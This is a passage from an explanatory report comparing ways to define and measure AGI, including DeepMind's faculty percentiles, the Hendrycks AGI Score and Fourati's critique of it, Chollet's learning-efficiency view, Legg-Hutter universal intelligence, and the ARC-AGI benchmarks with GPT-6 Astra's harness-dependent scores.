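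The paper names three main sources of uncertainty in these scores. The first is task quality, since badly written prompts or a narrow set of questions make a result less informative. The second is construct validity, since a test of attention might measure reading instead, or the system might have seen the answers in training. The third is randomness, since an AI can give very different answers when it repeats the same task, especially one with many steps.

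Errors like these add up when a rule covers all ten faculties. Suppose a system is above the median on every faculty, and each test has a 90% chance of showing it. If the errors are independent, all ten tests will come out right only about 35% of the time. Testing against the 99th percentile also takes a lot of people. Even if a system beat everyone in the sample on some faculty, the sample would need about 300 people before the testers could be 95% confident that the system was above the 99th percentile of the population.

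### The missing tests

When the framework came out in March 2026, nobody could have drawn up a complete profile by its rules because, as Burnell and colleagues acknowledged, there were large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. To help fill them, they announced a $200,000 contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, for new tests of these four faculties and of executive functions. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entrant's account of building a test of executive functions, explains that the contest was based on the premise that existing benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has solved a new problem or recognised an old one. The announcement invited entrants to try their tests on leading models, which is part of the first stage of the procedure. A representative sample of people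 must also take a test before it can be used to calculate a percentile.

DeepMind has since released another test, Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly (2026) introduced in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* as a measure of reliability. It consists of 544 simple prompts, such as counting the blocks on a table. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the prompts come in groups of four, each with one question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout. The aim is to test whether a model answers correctly every time, which is a stricter standard than answering correctly once. A model with a 95% chance of answering each prompt correctly would get all four in a group right only 81% of the time.

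The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. This is useful evidence about randomness, but the exam mostly covers skills like counting, reading and comparing, so it does little to fill the four gaps. The score is also not a percentile. Astra is far below the median if most adults would get nearly everything right, but near the median if they would make mistakes as often as it does. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, DeepMind is offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find harder tasks that the best models still get wrong.

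### One score, three comparison groups

The two DeepMind frameworks use different reference populations. The 2023 levels compare an AI with adults who have the relevant skill, while the 2026 procedure compares it with adults who have finished secondary school. The table illustrates the effect of this choice with a hypothetical AI that scores 70 on a 100-point test of preparing tax returns. It shows how the AI would rank in three groups, assuming that each group's scores follow a bell curve, and which 2023 level it would reach if that group were the standard.

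| Comparison group | Average score | Standard deviation | AI's percentile | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with secondary schooling | 40 | 15 | 98th | Expert |
| People who prepare tax returns for a living | 65 | 10 | 69th | Competent |
| Specialists in complicated returns | 82 | 8 | 7th | Below Competent |

The AI has done the same work in each row. A company could truthfully announce that its system outperforms 98% of adults at tax returns, even if 93% of specialists do them better than the system.

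Comparing a system with the broad sample of adults makes sense for faculties that everyone uses, such as attention. The comparison is much less demanding for specialist knowledge, which most of the sample never studied. Burnell and colleagues include legal, medical and financial knowledge under memory, so a system that had learned the textbooks could beat nearly everyone in the sample on those questions without being fit to practise law or medicine.

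Comparing the system with skilled people avoids this, but then someone has to decide who counts as skilled. Morris and colleagues were not consistent about this. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, which should mean better than 90% of people who can draw, but their reason was that its pictures were better than most people are able to draw. Most people can't draw well, so it might have rated lower against working illustrators.

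### Minimal AGI

Shane Legg, a co-author of both frameworks, also uses a simpler scale. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports his definitions from an interview with Hannah Fry. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. The level after full AGI is superintelligence.

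Minimal AGI differs slightly from Competent AGI. Most people can't program, so a system could be Minimal AGI without matching the median programmer. But it would have to be reliable at ordinary tasks, whereas a Competent AGI only has to reach its standard on "most" tasks. A system that was better than most lawyers and programmers but couldn't reliably count the people in a photograph might be Competent AGI without being Minimal AGI.

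In the interview, Legg gave Minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI to follow three to six years later. In September 2026, he told the Financial Times that it was premature to say AGI had been achieved, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

To check whether Minimal AGI had arrived by 2028, someone would need a list of the tasks that most people typically do and an acceptable error rate for each. People sometimes miscount objects, so one wrong answer on a counting test shouldn't rule a system out. But without an agreed error rate, two people could see the same 99% score on that test and disagree about whether the system qualified.

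Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. Almost nobody who has ever lived could pass it. His forecast has a similar date to Legg's, but his threshold is closer to what Einstein did than to what most people can do, which is the threshold Legg uses.

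### Do human percentiles suit machines?

One objection to both frameworks is that human percentiles are a poor fit for machines. Psychologists developed these tests and categories for human minds, but AI systems may work very differently and have some abilities that people lack, such as taking in text directly without seeing the letters. Burnell and colleagues accept that some human faculties may not matter for AI, and that AI may develop others that aren't on their list. They reply that they measure what a system can do, not how it does it. For instance, they test memory by checking whether a system can produce a fact when it needs to, regardless of what mechanism stores it.

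Comparing a system with people works well if the question is whether the system can do a particular thing. A hospital that wants to know whether an AI reads scans as accurately as its radiologists can compare their results without knowing how the AI works. It doesn't matter if the AI also has abilities that people lack, since these don't stop it from matching people on human abilities. Others can also check the comparison. The newsletter Import AI (2023) expressed hope that people trying to define AGI in policy could simply point to the 2023 levels, partly because human performance is measurable.

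The reply is weaker when a few tests are used to assess a whole faculty. If someone can repeat a long list of numbers backwards, a psychologist can infer that they have a good working memory and will probably cope well with complicated instructions. This inference relies on how human memory works. A language model has the whole list in its input, so it might reverse the list perfectly but still lose track of complicated instructions. Its 99th percentile score would be accurate for the test but a poor guide to its other abilities. Similarly, DALL-E 2 made better pictures than most people can draw, but it sometimes gave hands the wrong number of fingers, which a person who drew that well would be very unlikely to do.

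Using many tasks in different formats reduces this problem, because a system is less likely to do well on all of them through some trick that works on only one. How many tasks are enough depends on how well results on one predict results on another, and we can't infer that for machines from human data. Burnell and colleagues think there are good theoretical reasons to expect that a system that can't plan will struggle with long tasks, but they recognise that experiments are still needed to establish how each faculty relates to practical performance. One such experiment would be to give several AI systems both the planning tests and some month-long projects, and see whether the systems with the lowest planning scores are the ones that fail the projects.

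## Can progress toward AGI be given a single score?

DeepMind's procedure gives a separate result for each faculty and no total. Five months before it came out, 33 researchers had proposed a definition of AGI that does produce a total, in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its AGI Score runs from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

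A score like this would be useful because it would show how close a system is to AGI before it crosses the threshold, which a yes-or-no definition can't do. The score also covers a list of abilities that its designers fixed in advance, so a company can't pick only the ones its system is good at. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim was tested against several kinds of definition and failed on the score-based one, because the list includes tasks beyond those the systems do well on.

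### Where the ten abilities come from

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the dominant account of how human mental abilities fit together. Psychologists developed it by giving people many tests and applying factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The theory has three levels: a general factor, *g*, at the top, then broad abilities, such as reasoning, and then narrow ones, such as working out a rule from examples. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities and puts the number of narrow ones at over 80. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory to some extent, which is a good reason to start from it instead of inventing a new list.

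Hendrycks and colleagues left out touch and movement because they wanted to measure mental ability, not the quality of sensors or limbs. They divided the rest into ten abilities worth 10% each. They did not give reasoning more weight, even though reasoning tests strongly predict people's performance on other mental tests, because the same may not hold for AI. The table gives their results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, in points out of ten.

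| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve algebra and calculus problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a set of patterns | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
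| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a story days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Respond at once to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Some copies of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 a score of 58%, while the project website gives 57%. The summary table in those copies lists five points for working memory, but the detailed scores add up to four: two for text, one for images, one for combining different kinds of input and none for sound.

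The narrow abilities earn points under different rules. To earn both science points, a system needs the top mark in two of three subjects (physics, chemistry and biology) in Advanced Placement exams, which American students take at the end of secondary school. For finding rules, it takes a set of pattern puzzles called Raven's Progressive Matrices, once in words and once in pictures. Each version earns nothing below the human median, one point from there up to the 90th percentile, and two points above that. The system earns four points for avoiding hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) if it hallucinates on fewer than 5% of the questions in a test called SimpleQA, without going online. Otherwise it earns zero, whether the rate is 6% or 60%.

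Hendrycks and colleagues haven't published scores for any 2026 model. Their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the old figures in November. Other results give some hints about how newer models would score. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists 85% for GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles related to the reasoning part of the score. But *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that the model still had difficulty distinguishing questions it could answer correctly from those it couldn't, so it may not earn the four points for avoiding hallucinations. These results are too scattered to add up to a total, and the 57% score is for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025.

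### Should strengths make up for weaknesses?

Because the total is an ordinary average, a high score in mathematics can make up for a low one in memory. Compensability is the degree to which a score allows this. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a generally intelligent system should be at least adequate at everything essential. In people, poor working memory holds back reasoning, and a machine's weakest part often limits the whole. Hendrycks and colleagues more or less agree. They compare a mind to an engine and warn that a system with no long-term memory storage, and therefore a form of amnesia, could still score 90%.

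Fourati's solution is to replace the average with a generalized mean. Write the ten scores as fractions from 0 to 1, call them s1 to s10, and choose an exponent p. The generalized mean is then:

M(p) = ((s1^p + s2^p + … + s10^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. The formula is undefined when p is 0, but as p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean. The lower p is, the more the result depends on the lowest scores. For example, a system with two abilities, at 100% and 25%, would get 62.5% when p is 1, 50% as p approaches 0 and 40% when p is −1.

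No single value of p is obviously correct, so Fourati averages the results over every value from −1 to 1:

Score = ½ × ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

At much lower values of p, the result would be close to the system's worst score, and improvements in anything else would barely change it. Using the version of the scores that gives GPT-5 a total of 58%, Fourati found that GPT-5 fell to 24% and GPT-4 fell from 27% to 7%.

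### The number that replaces the zero

The weak point of this repair is GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage. The geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so one zero makes the result zero, however good the other nine scores are. When p is negative, the formula also requires dividing by zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces every zero with a small floor value of 0.000001.

The geometric mean depends heavily on the floor, even when the floor is close to zero. On the 57% profile, the other nine scores multiply to about 0.00726. Multiplying this by a floor of 0.000001 and taking the tenth root gives about 15%. A floor of 0.01 gives 39%. The table shows how the choice of floor affects each measure, with the other nine scores unchanged.

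| Score for memory storage | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 0% | 22% |
| 0.000001 | 57% | 15% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 57% | 39% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 49% | 48% |

Fourati's measure is steadier than the geometric mean because half of its range uses positive values of p, where a zero lowers the score less. It still rises from 23% to 36% when the floor changes from one tiny number to another. Fourati describes the floor as the lowest ability that the tests can detect, but the tests award whole points out of ten, so that would be 0.1. They can't distinguish a true ability of 0.000001 from one of 0.01.

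The last row shows what would happen if GPT-5 earned one point for storage, which it could do by remembering the gist of a 3,000-word story after 48 hours' worth of other experience. The ordinary average would rise by one point, while Fourati's measure would more than double.

How psychologists divide up memory has an even larger effect. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* lists 16 broad abilities, with a single entry for long-term storage and retrieval, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues count storage and retrieval separately. If Hendrycks and colleagues had combined the two and averaged their scores, GPT-5 would have got 20% for the combined ability, and there would have been no zero to replace. The ordinary average of the nine abilities would be 61%, and Fourati's measure would be about 54% instead of 23%.

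In support of the 24%, Fourati points out that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, much closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because the percentages measure different things. GPT-5.5's later score of 85% on those puzzles didn't show that it had 85% of an educated adult's abilities. The measure also depends on what goes into it. When Fourati applied it to 17 ordinary benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%. Fourati acknowledges that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and that a system missing an essential ability hasn't achieved some fraction of AGI.

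### Could an educated adult score 100%?

The argument about compensability does not affect the threshold for AGI, because an ordinary average and Fourati's measure both reach 100% only if all ten scores are 100%. The two measures differ only in how they score systems that fall short.

Most educated adults would probably fall short of the threshold too. Full marks require being in the top tenth on pattern puzzles, solving problems in multivariable calculus, keeping a musical beat and producing a short video, for instance of a grizzly bear catching a fish. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that people often need tools to make complicated images, and that 100% describes someone "highly proficient" who has mastered everything on the list, not just anyone with a degree. A system could therefore match a typical graduate on all ten abilities without counting as AGI, even though it would seem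 to meet their definition as worded.

GPT-5's score of 57% is hard to interpret because the results cover two models and no people. GPT-5 was already close to graduates if they typically score 65% on the same tests, but a long way behind if they typically score 95%. Giving the whole set of tests to a few hundred graduates would settle this, and their scores could then replace 100% as the threshold.

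### Do the tests mean the same thing for machines?

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) compares giving a human test to an AI with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might display a number even though the arm has no pulse. A test can avoid this problem only if it works consistently across different models, languages and settings, a property that *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) calls measurement invariance.

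Speed is probably the ability where this matters most. A person's reaction time depends on their nervous system, but an AI's also depends on the computers it runs on and how many other people are using them. GPT-5 lost most of its speed points because it was slow with images and sound. Faster chips could recover some of those points, and so bring GPT-5 closer to AGI, without any change to the model.

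Hendrycks and colleagues offer a partial answer by treating the pattern puzzles as a direct test of finding rules rather than a strong sign of a system's overall intelligence. This is sensible, but it weakens the case for using CHC theory, because the theory's categories come from how people's scores on different tests rise and fall together. If AI scores follow a different pattern, dividing the total into these ten equal parts is only a convention.

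Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the pattern in AI. Among 19 models with results on the same five benchmarks, a single general factor explained 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40–60% typically for people. This favors using a single score, but the figure is high partly because newer models tend to be better at everything. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, it fell to 77%. The factor also seems to be getting weaker. On four of the benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onwards, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. The later group had only four models, so the drop may not be real.

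After Krakauer removed the general factor, the remaining pattern matched CHC theory poorly. Models that were unusually good at school arithmetic also tended to be good at programming, while those that were unusually good at competition mathematics tended to be good at PhD-level science. Hendrycks and colleagues put both kinds of mathematics under one ability. With so few models, this isn't strong evidence for new categories, but it doesn't support the CHC categories either. None of the five benchmarks measured long-term memory storage, so the strong general factor doesn't justify assuming that a model with a high total score can store long-term memories.

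### Memory, or a way around it?

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system uses one strength to cover for a serious weakness elsewhere. One example is putting a whole codebase into a model's context window, the text it can take in at once, because it can't learn the codebase and remember it later. Another is searching the internet because the model's own recall is unreliable. To exclude these, the storage tests run in a new session with external tools such as search turned off. The hallucination test also runs without external tools. The system may still search when tested on current affairs, which account for one point of general knowledge.

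The argument for excluding workarounds is that they can fail just when someone relies on them. Long contexts take a lot of computation, and a model can lose track of what is in them. Hendrycks and colleagues think this approach fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. They also argue that search finds facts but doesn't replace a memory of private, changing experience. Relying on these workarounds doesn't give a model a normal memory, just as a person with severe amnesia still has impaired memory even if a notebook gets them through the day.

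On the other hand, people mostly care whether memory works. Suppose an assistant saves notes about each conversation and reads them before the next one. If it remembers a client's preferences after a month, at a reasonable cost, the client has little reason to care where it stored them. Burnell and colleagues would count the notes, because they test the whole system that people use. The rule against external tools doesn't settle whether the notes count, since they could just as well be considered a built-in part of the assistant.

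The warning about days and weeks is a testable prediction. Testers could give a system a month of real work, let it take unlimited notes, and then ask about details from the first week. If it failed, the notes would have been a poor substitute for memory. If it succeeded, the only reason left to withhold the points would be how its memory worked, which shouldn't matter to a definition based on what a system can do.

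### Would two graders agree?

The definition is a list of tasks, without a fixed set of questions or an automatic marking scheme. Anyone can assess a system on the tasks by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and others can judge whether the grading seems reasonable. Because the questions aren't fixed, it is harder for a developer to train a model on them. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise graders to reword questions, and they usually treat passing a named benchmark as necessary but not sufficient.

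The drawback is that two careful graders may get different totals. Some items have exact pass marks, such as making fewer than 15 errors in a card-sorting game where the rule changes without warning. Others depend on the listener's or reader's judgment, such as the two points for a synthetic voice that sounds natural. *Machine Psychometrics* calls for similar results when testers repeat a test, reword it or change the tool settings. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how closely independent graders agreed.

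A disagreement over a few points hardly matters for a model at 57%, but it matters much more for one near 100%, which is the threshold for AGI. One grader could declare a system AGI while another gave it 99% because it had missed an odd note in a piece of music.

### Reporting the whole profile

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing a system's scores on all ten abilities alongside the total, which they say could be misleading by itself. They also acknowledge that their examples are specific to English, that the knowledge tests cover only some subjects, and that other weights would be reasonable. They do not present the score as a direct predictor of automation, since it measures mental abilities and not the specialised know-how that employers pay for.

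A profile removes the need to choose p or a floor for the total, but each of its ten numbers is still a total of narrower scores. For example, GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning includes a zero for adapting when a rule changes. Fourati combined the parts of that ability with a weighted geometric mean, again replacing the zero with a floor of 0.000001, and got 19% instead of 70%. Publishing the narrower scores as well would let readers see the zero.

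A profile of abilities is more useful than a total score for deciding how to use a system. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for several models, with an uncertainty range for each. Two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall levels, but the models' profiles had broadly similar shapes. Language and factual knowledge were among the strongest abilities, and planning was among the weakest. An employer could reasonably use such a system to summarise reports but not to schedule a building project, even if its average were very high. Whether a zero matters also depends on the job. A system that drafts contracts doesn't need a sense of rhythm, but it must remember what the other side agreed to in the first week of a months-long negotiation.

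## Can AGI be defined by the ability to learn new things?

The definitions so far assess what a system can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that this is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. He proposed defining intelligence by how efficiently a system gains new skills.

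### Why skill can mislead

A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and could probably have learned many other things the same way. A chess program, however, may play well because its developers worked out a method and wrote it into the program. Chollet uses this difference to answer the complaint that critics change their standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. If skill at chess was only ever a sign of intelligence in people, critics have reason not to treat it as one in a program, and much of the intelligence behind the program's play belongs to its programmers. The same applies to any other single task, except learning a wide range of new skills.

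Chollet's measure sets a system's skill at a task against three other quantities:

- Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system has before it starts learning. Knowledge that has no bearing on the task hardly counts.
- Experience is the new and relevant information that the system receives while it learns. If a fast learner needs ten examples and a slow one needs a hundred, the measure charges the first for ten and the second for a hundred, even if both sit through all of them.
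- Generalization difficulty is how far the system has to go beyond whatever worked in training.

One of Chollet's examples illustrates generalization difficulty. A learner sees that −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but the next number, −0.1, is also true. A learner that had kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. The simplest rule for the past examples left out information needed to label the new one. If that rule had kept working, the generalization difficulty would have been zero, and the task would have earned the learner no credit.

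For each task, the score is roughly skill times generalization difficulty, divided by priors plus experience. The overall measure averages this over many tasks and gives more weight to the valuable ones. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new card game, one after 50 hands and the other after 50,000. The first counts as more intelligent by this measure.

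This gives a quantity but no threshold for AGI. ARC Prize, which now runs Chollet's tests, supplies a threshold in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. Chollet doesn't claim to have found the one true definition, and he agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when the goal is only to perform a fixed task. An airline that needs software to schedule its crews, for example, has no reason to care how the software became skilled. The difference between measuring skill and measuring learning matters when the work changes. A system given enough training data or built-in knowledge to do nearly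 every existing job could meet the Charter definition and still be a poor learner, and employers might not discover this until a new kind of job appeared.

### A formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had already taken generality to its limit. They condensed many informal definitions of intelligence into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then took "wide range" to mean every environment that a computer could simulate:

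Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far, including a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
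- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of the simple environments in the paper is a playground slide. On each turn the agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward now and a much larger one on the next turn. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, while one that looks two turns ahead climbs. To score highly, an agent would have to exploit patterns like this in a huge variety of environments. Deep Blue would do very badly because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter point out that even a crude learner that only tallies which actions have earned rewards would beat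 it.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is best. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Chollet's three numbers also show how preferring the simplest rule can go wrong.

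The weights cause a more practical problem for defining AGI. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. If describing a law office takes even a thousand bits more than describing a slide, being a brilliant lawyer adds practically nothing to the score. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some existing learning algorithms. The formula therefore gives no obvious human-level score to use as a threshold.

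Nobody can calculate the score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and K(μ), the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, is uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those programs keep running without producing an answer, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop.

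Legg and Hutter don't regard this as a fatal flaw. Nobody can check a sequence of numbers for every possible pattern either, but statisticians can still test whether it looks random. Legg and Hutter similarly suggest generating random programs to serve as environments, running the agent in each one, and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and warned that building a practical test was not straightforward.

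An approximation must also use a particular programming language, and a program that is short in one language may be long in another. If translating between two languages takes 20 bits, switching from one to the other can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect it to matter little for very capable agents.

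### From puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet's definition also depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so it has the same problem. But the 2019 paper came with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. To compare people and machines more fairly, the puzzles are designed to require only the "core knowledge" that some developmental psychologists think people are born with: that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry. The puzzles use no words or learned symbols such as arrows.

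In March 2025, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format (ARC Prize, 2025). A year later, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with simple video games that have "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals" (ARC Prize, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, and has to try the actions to find out what they do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways.

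According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games that ARC Prize uses for its own evaluations, and 55 private games for competitions. The semi-private games are an imperfect held-out test because running a commercial model on them usually means sending them to the company's servers.

For the human baseline, ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This excludes people who got stuck, so the baseline probably reflects a slightly better player than the median participant.

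An AI's score for a level is the square of the ratio of human actions to AI actions. The benchmark's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the example of a level that takes a person 10 actions and an AI 100, for which the AI scores 1%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that an AI that needs only twice as many actions as people scores 25%. Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes an AI that wins by trying everything. In Chollet's terms, the number of actions is a rough measure of experience, since each action gives the player more information about the game.

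Each version of the test has fallen faster than the one before:

| Version | Released | Early result | High result | Time from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, late 2024) | About 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (best contest entry of 2025) | 89.2% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | About 15 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.51% (best model at launch) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | About 5 months |

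The 24% comes from Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, and the 89.2% from ARC Prize's *Results*.

Progress was far from steady. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that models took four years to go from 0% to 5% on the first version of ARC-AGI. Then o3, which had trained on the public practice puzzles, scored 75.7% within a $10,000 spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. By July 2026, the best OpenAI model had reached 7.8% on that version and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%.

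### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. The other, called the provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize ran both at six settings for how much the model reasons:

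| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results with each harness, and they come from different effort settings. A third, that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, comes from the run that scored 98.6%. In that run Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. This result contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that people would still use fewer actions than AI even after AI learned to finish the games.

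Different performances can produce a score of 62.7%, so it isn't the share of games Astra solved. A system would get roughly that score by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching people exactly on levels worth 63% of the total and failing the rest. The 96% figure is easier to understand, but a level on which Astra saved one action counts as much toward it as one on which it saved a hundred.

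The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as the model's real one. There is a good case for using the standard harness, because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so differences in scores reflect the models, and it supplies all the information a player needs to solve the games. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should succeed under these conditions.

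OpenAI had argued for the other harness in late July, about five weeks before Astra's results came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. A footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that the two settings bring the test closer to real use and don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

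The adapter is also closer to the conditions of the human test, because the participants could remember their thinking from one move to the next. To reproduce the standard harness, ARC Prize would have had to make them forget everything after each move except what they had written down. The adapter score is therefore better for comparing Astra with people, though the standard score is better for comparing models with each other. The adapter contains no information about the games and no strategy for playing them, so it is an exaggeration to say that the 99.9% came from the harness.

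Other harnesses give the model more help with reasoning. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test its predictions against what happened, and use the program to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness and 13.33% without it. Chollet's argument about chess programs applies here, since the designers supplied a method of investigation that the model might not have used on its own. Similarly, when Astra could write and execute code during a run, ARC Prize attributed the result to the model and its tools together, because the human participants had no such tools.

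The gap between the two harnesses hasn't closed since. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

### Why a perfect score isn't proof

When it launched ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize said that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after Astra's result. It argues that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and a definite way to win, while the real world is complicated and open-ended. The games are also short. Participants got through about nine in 90 minutes, so the test covers learning that takes people around ten minutes. ARC Prize's definition requires a system to learn any skill that people can, including those that take years, such as a trade or a foreign language.

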